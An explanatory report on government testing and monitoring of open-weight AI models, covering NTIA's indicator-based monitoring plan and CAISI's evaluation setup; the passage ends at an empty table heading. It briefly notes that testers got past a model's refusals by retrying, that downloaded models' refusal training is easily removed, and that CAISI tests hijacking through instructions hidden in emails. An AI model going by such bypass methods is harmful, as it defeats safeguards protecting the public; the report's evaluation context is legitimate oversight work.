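# Government testing and monitoring of released open-weight AI models

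## What is an open-weight model, and what changes once it is released?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model that anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts until the model produces useful output. They determine how the model behaves, and after training they are stored in files that can be copied like any others. Meta, Google, Mistral and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai have all published weights. Other developers keep the weights of their best models private. Government offices in the United States and the United Kingdom test published models and report what the models can do, but neither office can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

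*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British testing office, distinguishes closed-weight from open-weight models by who can access the weights. Closed weights are private and can be reached only through interfaces the developer controls, while anyone can download open weights. When someone uses a closed-weight model, their request goes to the provider's servers, the model runs there, and only the answer comes back. With an open-weight model, the user can download the files and run the model on a machine they own or rent, without sending the developer anything. The largest models need more computing power than most people have at home, so many users go through a hosting company instead. This feels much like using a closed model, but the developer doesn't control which company hosts the copy or how.

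A developer can release a model's weights but keep its training data and training code private, so an open-weight model is not necessarily "open-source", though official documents sometimes use the two terms loosely.

Copies of released models spread quickly. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for open-weight models, reports that Hugging Face, the main public repository, hosts more than 200,000 text-generation models. In July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old.

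### The controls that end at release

A provider that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can keep managing the model for as long as it offers the service. Most of that management depends on every request passing through those servers.

| Control | How it works with closed weights | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The provider examines requests and looks for signs of misuse | Ends for downloaded copies, which run on private systems out of the developer's sight |
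| Bans | The provider closes the accounts of users who break its rules | Ends, because a downloaded copy needs no account |
| Filters | Classifiers, which are programs that sort text into allowed and forbidden, screen requests and answers | Whoever runs the copy decides whether to use one |
| Patching | The provider changes the model or its filters once, and every user gets the fix | The developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it |
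| Withdrawal | The provider switches the service off | The developer can stop offering the download, which slows the spread and leaves existing copies running |

In 2026, the US Commerce Department blocked two of Anthropic's closed-weight models, Mythos and Fable. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, one of them went offline apparently only days after a government office had tested it. This was possible because the model ran as a service that could be switched off. If the weights had been on Hugging Face, the same order could have closed the official download page but done little about the copies already made.

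A developer that publishes weights often also sells access through its own servers, where every control in the table still works. But a user who is banned there can download the weights and keep using the model. This is why AISI says a developer cannot apply monitoring, classifiers and bans universally after publication, and describes the loss of control as permanent. A company can release a closed model later, but it cannot withdraw weights it has already published.

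### Safeguards in the model and around it

Bans, monitors and filters are system-level safeguards, which the provider applies outside the model. Model-level safeguards are built into the weights. The most common is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests.

When someone asks a hosted model for a program to break into a company's network, a classifier may stop the request before the model processes it. If the request gets through, the model may refuse because its developer trained it to. Another classifier may catch a harmful answer before it reaches the user, and the provider may then close the account. Anyone who downloads the same model gets only the trained refusal, which they can often remove easily. Sometimes repeating the request is enough. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model from 2026, refused some of UK AISI's cybersecurity tasks,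 the testers tried again a few times until it complied.

Some developers publish a filter along with the weights. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes such a filter as trivial for users to disable but still worth having. As long as people leave it on, it guards against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and it gives companies that build products on the model a ready-made component.

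The distinction also matters for interpreting test results. Testing through a provider's service measures the model together with whatever the provider has added, while testing downloaded weights with no filter attached measures the model alone, which is closer to what someone determined to misuse it would have.

### Why governments do not treat release as a plain harm

Alongside the risks, UK AISI lists many benefits of open-weight models. An organisation can host a model privately, so no data goes back to the provider. It can adapt the model to its own tasks, and it pays only for computing power. Its software can also depend on the model, because no provider can alter or retire it. Some kinds of safety research require the weights, including some of the work done by UK AISI's own Model Transparency team.

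The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US Commerce Department agency that advises the president on these subjects, reached a similar view after collecting 332 public comments. Its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) also argues that open weights let less wealthy groups take part in AI development and reduce a few large companies' control of the market.

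The economic value of these benefits is unclear. *Beyond the Binary* says that studies of the economic effect of advanced open-weight models are scarce, and instead cites an estimate that open science in general adds €65–95 billion a year to the European Union's output. That figure covers far more than AI models, so it is weak evidence about them. The practical benefits are better established, but they have the same source as the risks. Nobody can change a downloaded copy of a model from outside, so a hospital can rely on its copy staying the same, but nobody can fix that copy, or a criminal's, from outside either.

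### Capability evaluations, benchmarks and marginal risk

Government testing of these models consists largely of capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do. In one, UK AISI gave models 70 short cybersecurity tasks, allowed five attempts at each, and recorded the average success rate. Eighteen require a technical background but little security experience. The hardest eight are meant for people with at least ten years of experience.

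A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. An example is a set of a hundred mathematics problems with an answer key. If one model solves 80 and another solves 60, their scores can be compared as long as both had the same problems under the same conditions. Keeping the set fixed can mean leaving out available tasks. UK AISI has 96 cybersecurity tasks in its full collection, but it used only 70 so that it could compare new models with old ones.

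NTIA assesses the harm a release could do by its marginal risk, meaning the risk that an open-weight model adds beyond what existing technologies already allow. A high score is not enough to determine this. For example, a model that can explain a software flaw already described in a public database adds little risk, but it adds much more if it can also turn the description into a working attack for someone who could not have written one.

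NTIA assesses marginal risk against existing technologies, including closed-weight models. An open-weight model may therefore carry marginal risk even if it brings no new ability, because it offers an existing ability without the provider's controls. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* says that marginal risks and benefits would be extremely difficult to quantify even with a perfect forecast of model performance. Testers can count the tasks a model solves, but to estimate marginal risk they must also judge what a would-be attacker could have done without the model.

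### The bodies that do the testing

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the main US government office for testing AI models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name fits an executive order that told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) describes this change across the government. The office's published evaluations of open-weight models carry the name CAISI.

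According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the center's work includes voluntary standards, voluntary agreements with developers, and evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, mainly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems, including for hidden backdoors. It cannot order anyone to withdraw a model, and Transformer notes that nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies has a legal duty to listen to it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that in June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to put the center into law.

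CAISI, the US government's AI-testing office, has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The article reported in November that CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. White House officials had told it in June to halt publication of its model assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The halt was not complete, since NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released on 16 June.

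UK AISI was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* justified state testing on the grounds that evaluations touching on national security require very sensitive knowledge, which only governments can use. It also included open-source systems in the institute's scope from the start. UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers, so it cannot recall a model. Transformer nonetheless credits it with more influence than CAISI, partly because the institute feeds its findings into regulation and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the British authority on computer security.

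The International Network, which connects offices of this kind, began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The Network works on evaluation methods and has no authority over developers or their models. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the Network's first guidance document, which advises evaluators on choosing benchmarks, drawing out a model's best performance and making results comparable.

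### Testing without permission, after the fact

A government office needs the developer's help to test a closed-weight model before launch. CAISI gets this help through agreements, and developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released. The arrangement remains voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set out a framework for early government access, but the order states that the framework does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

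Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a government office can test them without asking the developer. Hansen reported in *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* that in February 2026 NIST sought companies that could set up newly released open-weight models quickly for CAISI, run them reliably and keep none of the test data. Being able to test without asking matters most for developers that do not voluntarily give CAISI early access to their models. Tom's Hardware lists Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic as giving early access, but not DeepSeek or Z.ai.

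A developer can invite testers in before release, but a government office that relies on the published weights gets its results only after release, which nobody can reverse. In July 2026 UK AISI said it would test Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on the same basis as earlier open-weight models once its weights were public, when anyone else could have them too. NTIA had warned in 2024 that, without better research and monitoring, evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model's weights might appear only after developers had built or released models with the dangerous capabilities.

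## Why monitor all open-weight models instead of judging each release?

Testing after release usually comes too late to change the model itself, but the results can inform decisions about models that developers have not released yet. NTIA outlined a plan for using evidence this way in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the July 2024 report that President Biden had requested in an executive order on AI. NTIA advised the government to monitor open-weight models as a group and to prepare its responses in advance.

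### The argument for waiting and watching

NTIA's report chapter *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* considers whether the government should restrict the release of weights, monitor the models and build the capacity to respond, or accept and promote openness. NTIA chose monitoring because it thought the evidence on marginal risk was too weak to justify restrictions in 2024 or to rule them out for later models.

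NTIA also thought that a ban would make it harder to collect better evidence. If developers can't publish weights, researchers and regulators can't observe how people use them, so a government that bans early may never learn whether the ban was needed.

A government that waits can still restrict future models, but not those already released. Monitoring is therefore useful only if it gives some warning before an open-weight model has a dangerous capability, and most of NTIA's design is meant to provide that warning.

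### Collect, evaluate, act

To collect evidence, NTIA wants the government to keep a portfolio of risks, including unlikely ones. For each risk, officials would choose one or more indicators to measure over time and set a threshold for each, at which they would consider changing policy. They would also list possible responses.

Some of the indicators NTIA suggests are technical, including whether models can handle images and sound as well as text, whether AI agents can act outside the chat window, how often a model invents facts, and how much racial bias it shows. Others concern society, such as how widely people have adopted a system or how easily they can buy physical materials that would be dangerous in combination with AI.

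NTIA especially values leading indicators, which officials can use to predict what open-weight models will be able to do later. These include the performance of today's best closed-weight models and the relative speed at which open and closed models improve, which can show when an open model is about to catch up. NTIA therefore recommends audits of the most capable closed models, and wants them to be compulsory where the law allows. It also asks the government to decide which models should be tested before their developers publish the weights. NTIA still allows for judging individual releases, but it wants those judgements to draw on a wider programme of observation and research.

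To evaluate the evidence, officials would first look at the capability lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one. NTIA calls this the "policymaking runway". If a closed model gains an ability in January and an open model matches it in October, the government has nine months to prepare. Officials would also track open models' persistent weaknesses and what is known about their training data.

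They would then need definitions of which models deserve attention, and NTIA lists ten factors to consider:

- the number of parameters (another word for weights)
- the computing power used in training
- the training data
- the architecture and training methods
- the range of tasks the model can perform
- specific harmful uses
- the number of people and systems that use the model or feel its effects
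- abilities that nobody trained for
- measured performance on particular tasks
- the kinds of information the model can process, such as text, images or genetic data.

The list is long because a single number goes out of date quickly. Biden's order defined the models of concern partly by size, with a minimum of tens of billions of parameters. Meta's Llama 3 8B has only eight billion, yet it beat the older Llama 2 70B, which meets the minimum, on a number of benchmarks. For the same reason, NTIA wants the evaluating staff to include social scientists and lawyers as well as engineers.

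The government would consider acting once an indicator had crossed its threshold and the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. The strictest option would be to forbid a developer to offer a model to the public in any form. The government could also allow hosted access while keeping the weights private, give selected researchers access, or prohibit platforms from hosting certain weights. Without limiting access to the model, it could restrict dangerous materials, encourage better filters against fraudulent email, or strengthen the systems that an attacker would target. NTIA expected these measures to be the most effective way to reduce risk in many cases.

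### One risk worked through

The report's appendix applies the method to the risk that AI models let more people make weapons, and in smaller teams, which makes a malicious person inside the country more likely to make and use one. NTIA treats this separately from the risk that skilled scientists use AI to invent more powerful weapons.

The template has two indicators. One is the education a person needs to make the weapon with a model's help, ranging from a specialised doctorate to an average adult's education. The other is where that person can get the materials, ranging from a heavily regulated supplier to a local shop. To measure these, evaluators could begin by red-teaming the best open and closed models, deliberately trying to get harmful help from them. Specialists would then judge how much each model helps, what equipment a person would still need, and whether the model finds a method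 that uses materials that are easier to get.

The two indicators form a grid. Each number in it stands for a response that the responsible agency could consider:

- 0: do nothing
- 1: restrict open weights and access to closed models, for specific classes of model
- 2: restrict access to specific materials
- 3: put security controls on fine-tuning (further training) of closed models with certain data, such as biological or chemical data.

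| Source of materials | Average person | Specialised bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Specialised master's degree | Specialised doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Specialty supplier, no legal restrictions | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Specialty supplier, light regulation | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 0 |
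| Specialty supplier, heavy regulation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that, even with a model's help, only someone with a specialised doctorate could make the weapon using materials from a lightly regulated supplier. The grid entry is 0. A year later, testers find that someone with a master's degree could make it with a new model's help. The rules on materials have not changed, but the entry is now "1 or 2", so the agency would consider restricting that class of models or tightening the sale of materials. If the next model can guide a hobbyist, the agency could also consider option 3.

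Restricting models is a possible response in 11 of the grid's 16 cells and the only response in two. Both of those cells are in the bottom row, presumably because the government already regulates those materials heavily and can do little more to restrict them. Restricting models works better if testers found the capability in a closed model, because the government can still act before an open model has the same capability. If they found it in a model whose weights are already public, a restriction may stop the next such model but will not remove this one. NTIA makes this point elsewhere in the report, but the grid has the same entry for both cases, which is a serious omission in a template about open weights.

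NTIA's *Appendix* presents the grid as an illustration of the process and leaves the actual thresholds and responses to specialists. The grid has no rule, for example, for establishing that a person with a master's degree "can" make the weapon. Evaluators would have to decide how many people to test, how many must succeed, and how to test this without anyone making a weapon.

### Why one release is too small a unit

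The main reason to monitor all open-weight models is that a release's marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that of existing models, depends on what those models can already do. Even an official who judges releases one at a time needs up-to-date knowledge of the others. The same model could add a lot of risk in March and almost none in September if a stronger one came out in between.

People also change models after release. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 (Uren, 2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*). An official who tests Kimi K2.5 learns only part of what the new model can do.

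Models can also be used together. Evo, a model for designing DNA, RNA and proteins, has about seven billion parameters, too few to meet the size threshold in Biden's order. NTIA observes that specialised biological tools take expertise to use. A capable chat model might supply some of that expertise, and testing the two models separately would miss what someone could do with both.

The leading developer changes too. In 2024, NTIA's example of rapid progress came from Meta. Two years later, developers who want a model they can download and modify increasingly start with DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen, according to Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. A monitoring programme built around Meta's releases would have missed this shift.

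Finally, a single test cannot show a trend. To learn whether open models are catching up with closed ones, testers need to measure both repeatedly on comparable tasks. Training costs also change. In a footnote, NTIA cites a rule of thumb from the former head of the AI company Mosaic that the cost of training a model of a given capability falls to a quarter each year. If it held, a $100 million training run would cost about $1.6 million three years later, and many more organisations could afford one. NTIA points out that this gives regulators a reason to lower thresholds, because smaller models become dangerous enough to include, but also a reason to raise them, because a rule that covers thousands of developers may be impossible to enforce.

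A public series of measurements also depends on someone continuing to publish it, which the White House's halt on CAISI's assessments makes harder.

### Objections to monitoring by indicator

NTIA's report called for thresholds but did not set any. Without them, officials who see a worrying result must decide on the spot how serious it is, while developers and rival agencies press for the answer they prefer. NTIA had good reasons to leave the values open in one report. The evidence was thin in 2024, specialists in weapons or cybersecurity are better placed to choose the values, and a poorly chosen threshold can do harm. But those reasons become weaker each year that nobody else sets the thresholds.

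The timing of evidence is a harder problem. NTIA conceded that proof of danger might come only after a model's release, and it proposes testing closed models as an early warning. CAISI's voluntary agreements already give the government some access to the models it would need. But this approach works only if open models continue to trail closed ones by long enough for the government to act. If the lag shrank to a few months, Congress would be unlikely to pass a law in time, and the government would have to rely on its existing powers.

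Monitoring can also let a government avoid deciding whether to intervene. Under NTIA's scheme, a government only has to "consider" intervening when an indicator crosses a threshold, and the template lets the agency decline every option in the grid. An administration that finds the choice uncomfortable could keep paying for tests indefinitely. A defender of this approach would reply that an automatic ban could suppress a useful model because of one faulty test, and that a prepared list of responses at least saves time.

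That reply assumes that someone has the authority to act on the list. NTIA's *Recommendations* acknowledges that in 2024 the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks. CAISI, which now does most of the testing, cannot issue regulations, though Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* suggests that CAISI's findings could lead other agencies to do so. This is the strongest of the three objections because better measurement would not answer it.

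### The case for restriction, and the case against watching at all

Some critics would rather check models before release than monitor them afterwards. *Check Before Launch*, from the American think tank Third Way, argues for mandatory vetting of frontier models by either CAISI or licensed private auditors. CAISI would block models with unacceptably high risks and let safer ones through. The case is strongest for open-weight models, because nobody can correct a mistaken approval.

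Vetting models before release would let the government decide whether they are released, which testing afterward cannot do. But it would bind only developers within the government's reach, and DeepSeek and Moonshot publish from China. NTIA warned that the effectiveness of restrictions on weights would depend largely on agreement between countries. It also expected constitutional challenges in the United States, where courts might treat some weights as protected speech. Rules based on what a model demonstrably does, such as evading human control, would probably fare better in court than rules based on what it expresses.

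The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes a middle option in which American laboratories would get the antitrust exemption they want so that they can cooperate on security. In exchange, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, each after passing an independent risk evaluation.

Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that government restriction is currently a greater danger than open weights, and that cybersecurity concerns should apply to AI in general, not to one way of releasing it. On that view, there is little reason to monitor open weights specifically, although Cato accepts there may be valid questions about Chinese models in some infrastructure. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that a July 2026 letter from more than 70 companies, including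 Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, also urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The letter is not an argument against monitoring, since its signatories conceded that the models carry "real and distinct risks".

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom NTIA cites, raise a deeper objection that safety is not a property of a model, since harm depends on how and where people use it. If they are right, governments should spend their effort on defences such as email filters and controls on materials. But the people who run those defences still need to know when attackers are likely to gain a new ability. They can learn this from monitoring even if the government never restricts a model, which is probably the best argument for monitoring.

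### What the United States built

President Trump rescinded Biden's order in 2025. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave CAISI a different assignment, which was to lead evaluations of American and adversary AI systems, according to House Science Committee (2026). The White House expanded on this in its AI Action Plan the following month. The table compares the plan's instructions on evaluation, taken from AGORA's archive copy, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), with NTIA's design.

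| Item | NTIA's design, 2024 | Action Plan, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models to watch | Advanced open-weight models in general, with closed ones for comparison | Chinese frontier models and other adversary systems; frontier models whose developers cooperate |
| Early warning from closed models | Audits, compulsory where the law allows | National security tests in partnership with developers |
| Gap to measure | Open against closed | American against adversary |
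| Adoption | How widely people use a model, whatever its origin | How widely people use foreign AI systems |
| Risks | A portfolio, with indicators for each risk | Cyberattacks, weapons, backdoors and foreign influence, without indicators |
| Thresholds | One for each indicator, without values | None in the instructions to CAISI |
| Responses | A prepared list for each risk | None tied to a test result |
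| Political content | Not among the suggested indicators | Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship |

Both designs include reasons to test closed models early. The Action Plan's reasoning resembles NTIA's, since it describes the risks in American frontier models as a likely preview of what foreign adversaries will soon possess. The designs differ most in what they compare. When CAISI carried out its instructions in September 2025, it tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones and counted downloads. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* shows that one of the four was OpenAI's gpt-oss, an open-weight model. The comparison therefore measured a gap between countries. That gap overlaps with the one between open and closed models because most leading open models are Chinese, but a comparison between countries would miss a dangerous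 open release by an American company.

In August, Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the administration's new voluntary review of frontier models exempts open-weight models from American companies, and that the White House had no plans to publish the review's framework. The exemption fits the Action Plan, which leaves the decision to release weights fundamentally to the developer. The plan also gives NTIA the new task of helping small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models.

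No government appears to have published, by December 2026, a numerical level of capability or risk at which it would restrict open-weight models. Existing thresholds are based on the computing power used in training. Biden's order required testing before release for models, including open ones, whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models*. That rule ended with the order. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model, including an open-weight one, poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act places duties on the developers of such models but does not specify which test result should lead officials to change their policy.

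In November 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives published a report on American companies' reliance on Chinese open-weight models. It warns that the risks are increasing as the models improve, and that ordinary security evaluations might miss the problems. Uren called this part "a bit handwavy" and noted that the same could be true of any AI system.

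## How does a government test a model it has downloaded?

The setup appendix of CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows what an ordinary evaluation of an open-weight model involves. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, ran them on its own cloud servers and tested the model on nine capability benchmarks. It also tested how often the model refuses harmful requests and whether an attacker can hijack it by hiding instructions in the emails and documents it reads. The scores depend on both the weights and how the testers run the model, so much of the appendix explains choices CAISI made before testing began.

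### Getting the model to run properly

A downloaded model is a set of files that someone must serve before it can be tested. Serving means loading the weights onto processors and running software that passes requests to the model and returns its output. CAISI used Nvidia H200, B200 and B300 processors.

Faults in the software that runs the model can lower its score without leaving any sign of the cause. The software might cut a long input short or misread the model's request to use a tool. Paying a hosting company to run the model brings other problems. The Israeli firm A Security had to restrict its DeepSeek runs to one provider's route because earlier runs through another provider had "heavy fallback", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*.

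CAISI also had to decide which version of the weights to serve. Each weight takes up 16 bits of memory in the full FP16 version of GLM-5.2 and eight in the FP8 version. Quantisation, the rounding that produces the smaller version, makes a model much cheaper to run. A model with 500 billion weights would need about 1,000 gigabytes in FP16 and 500 in FP8, so the FP8 version would fit on half as many processors.

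The smaller version is also less precise, since 16 bits can encode 65,536 different values and eight bits only 256. Models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and rounding slightly changes the probability of each next token. The model usually still picks the same token, but over a task that takes thousands of them, one different choice early on can lead to a different result.

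CAISI chose the FP8 version because Z.ai seems to serve that one. That makes sense for measuring what most people get, but someone with enough processors can run the full version and may get slightly better results.

It is harder to tell which version of DeepSeek V4 Pro CAISI tested in April 2026. According to SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies AI hardware, DeepSeek's own version mixes 4-bit and 8-bit numbers, and most setups available on release day used that version, except those for the H200 and one AMD chip. CAISI (2026) ran V4 Pro on H200 and B200 processors but did not give the number format in its write-up, so another laboratory repeating the test would have to guess.

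### Settings, and a check on the whole setup

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with the settings that Z.ai recommends. Two of them, temperature and top_p, control how random the choice of each token is. Others limit how much text the model can take in and how long its answer can be. If the answer limit is too low, the model stops partway through a solution and gets no credit. CAISI also kept the model's earlier reasoning available to it as it worked, and set reasoning effort to maximum. Reasoning effort can affect results a lot. GLM-5.3, the next model in the series, has three effort levels, and a test at the lowest would show little about what the model can do at the highest.

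The wording of the prompt affects the result. For the mathematics benchmarks, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Scores were 5–10% lower without it. On a set of problems from the Stanford Math Tournament, GLM-5.2 got 97.8% with the prompt, ahead of the 95.7% scored by Anthropic's Opus 4.8. A 5–10% drop would have put GLM-5.2 behind, at roughly 88–93%. CAISI doesn't say whether the other models received the same prompt.

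The developer's recommended settings are a sensible default, partly because using them makes it hard for the developer to complain that testers held its model back. But Z.ai has no reason to recommend the settings that work best for writing attack software, and an attacker can try as many settings as they like.

To check its setup, CAISI ran two benchmarks for which Z.ai had published scores. GPQA-Diamond is a set of multiple-choice, graduate-level science questions, and AIME 2026 is a mathematics competition for high-school students. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's results on both and took this as evidence that it had made no configuration errors and that quantisation had not significantly weakened the model.

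This kind of fidelity check would catch a serious fault but can miss smaller ones. CAISI's GPQA-Diamond score was 91.4%, with a standard error of two percentage points, so the check could easily miss a one-point loss. Both benchmarks also use self-contained questions, so a fault that appears only after fifty rounds of tool use would not affect their scores. CAISI's cybersecurity and programming tests depend on such long runs. For V4 Pro, CAISI repeated only GPQA-Diamond.

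### The scaffold and the token budget

A model only produces text, so it needs other software, called a scaffold, to do anything on a computer. CAISI used a simple scaffold, a ReAct agent, which comes with Inspect, UK AISI's testing software. The scaffold gives the model a task and a list of tools. The model reasons about the task and writes a command. The scaffold runs the command on a test machine and returns the output, which the model uses to choose its next step. This continues until the model submits an answer or reaches its limit.

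Giving every model the same scaffold makes the comparison fairer, but a model may do better with a scaffold its own developer designed for it. CAISI says its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real software bugs, tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model gets), the scaffold and the token budget.

The token budget limits how much the model can read and write during a task. CAISI counts three quantities and gives each a different weight:

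weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Output is everything the model writes. Unique input counts each passage once, while total input counts it every time the model reads it. The two differ because the model has no memory between steps, so the scaffold resends the whole conversation each time.

Suppose that each step adds 3,000 tokens to the conversation, 1,000 written by the model and 2,000 returned by a tool. After 100 steps, the model has written 100,000 tokens. The conversation is 300,000 tokens long, but because the model has reread it at every step, total input is about 15 million. The weighted total is:

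100,000 + (0.23 × 300,000) + (0.02 × 15,000,000) = 469,000

That is just within the 500,000 weighted tokens that CAISI allows for each SWE-Bench Verified task. Rereading accounts for almost two thirds of the total, and its share grows as the conversation gets longer. After 200 steps, the weighted total would be about 1.54 million, more than three times as high. CAISI allows a million for PortBench, its own programming benchmark, and for CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking puzzles. In this example, the model could take about 104 steps under the smaller limit and 156 under the larger one, so doubling the limit allows only about 50% more steps.

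The percentages resemble the relative prices companies charge for tokens. OpenAI charges 17% as much for new input to GPT-5.4 mini as for output, and 1.7% as much for input its servers have recently processed. DeepSeek's figures for V4 Pro are 50% and 0.4%. Rereading is therefore much cheaper for a DeepSeek customer than CAISI's formula implies, and a real user could afford longer runs than the test allows. Someone who runs the weights at home pays for electricity and processors instead of tokens, and can leave the model working for a week.

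ExploitBench, a public benchmark on turning flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, has a different limit of 300 messages per task. GLM-5.2's score on it varies between publications. CAISI's assessment gives 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9 points. Later in July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it at 24%, and Z.ai's own figure is 24.4%, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. Neither government publication explains the difference, but it suggests that a two- or three-point gap between models from different reports is weak evidence that one is better.

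### Why CAISI switched off the closed models' filters

CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with closed-weight models including Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. For the capability tests, it used versions of these three without their system-level safeguards, because a filter could stop a hacking task halfway through and make the model look less capable than it is. CAISI left every model's trained refusals in place. It did not test abliterated models, whose weights have been altered to remove those refusals.

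The resulting comparison is a fair measure of ability, but not of what an attacker can get. GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% on ExploitBench, nearly twice GLM-5.2's 21.4%. The public version of GPT-5.5 has its safeguards on, so someone using it for the same tasks might do much worse. Anyone with suitable processors can use GLM-5.2 exactly as CAISI did, and can also remove its refusals. For an attacker, the practical gap is therefore probably smaller than the gap in scores, and the open model could be more useful.

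The right configuration depends on what officials want to know. The filters should be off when they estimate the capability lag, because they need to measure the closed models' full ability. To estimate a new open-weight model's marginal risk, they need to test closed models with the filters on, since attackers can already use them in that form. CAISI switched the filters on for its tests of refusals and hijacking because it wanted to measure the versions the public uses. It tested GLM-5.2 and the other open-weight models without any added filter.

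### Testing the weights or testing the service

Z.ai also sells access to its models through an API, which lets other programs send requests to a model on the company's servers. CAISI did not run its tests through this API, DeepSeek's API, or any outside company's. It warns that tests run that way may give different results, especially for security and safeguards.

A government has to test a company's service to see the controls that aren't in the model's weights. Z.ai says it has several layers of protection for GLM-5.3, including systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and that only verified users will get its most sensitive cybersecurity functions, according to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. Testing the weights alone also can't show where a company stores its customers' requests, how long it keeps them or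 who can read them. To learn that, testers would have to examine the app, the data it sends and the company's practices.

For the same reason, a finding about the app, for example that it sends conversations to servers in China, may not apply to someone who runs the weights privately. A government that wants to advise both kinds of user has to test both the app and the downloaded model.

Testing downloaded weights lets CAISI repeat a test on the same files a year later, whereas a company can change the model behind its API at any time. It also helps keep the test questions secret. Testers who use an API have to send their questions to the developer, who could train the next model on them. CAISI's request that hosting companies keep no test data, which Hansen reported, serves the same purpose. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which built a chemistry benchmark with the centre, told FedScoop, in *Scale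 publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests.

Results on private tests can differ greatly from a developer's claims. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's. On PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%, and CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6. The gap could also reflect the particular skill PortBench measures, rewriting a program in another programming language, so it does not prove that Z.ai trained on public tests.

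### How long the assessments take

The table lists the assessments of open-weight models that the US and UK offices had published by December 2026. CAISI's first assessment covered three DeepSeek models, and its next covered Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* lists the three DeepSeek models. In July 2026, UK AISI published its first public analysis of the gap between open and closed models on cyber tasks. NIST also lists an item on GLM-5.3.

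| Model | Release date | Tester | Assessment date | Days between |
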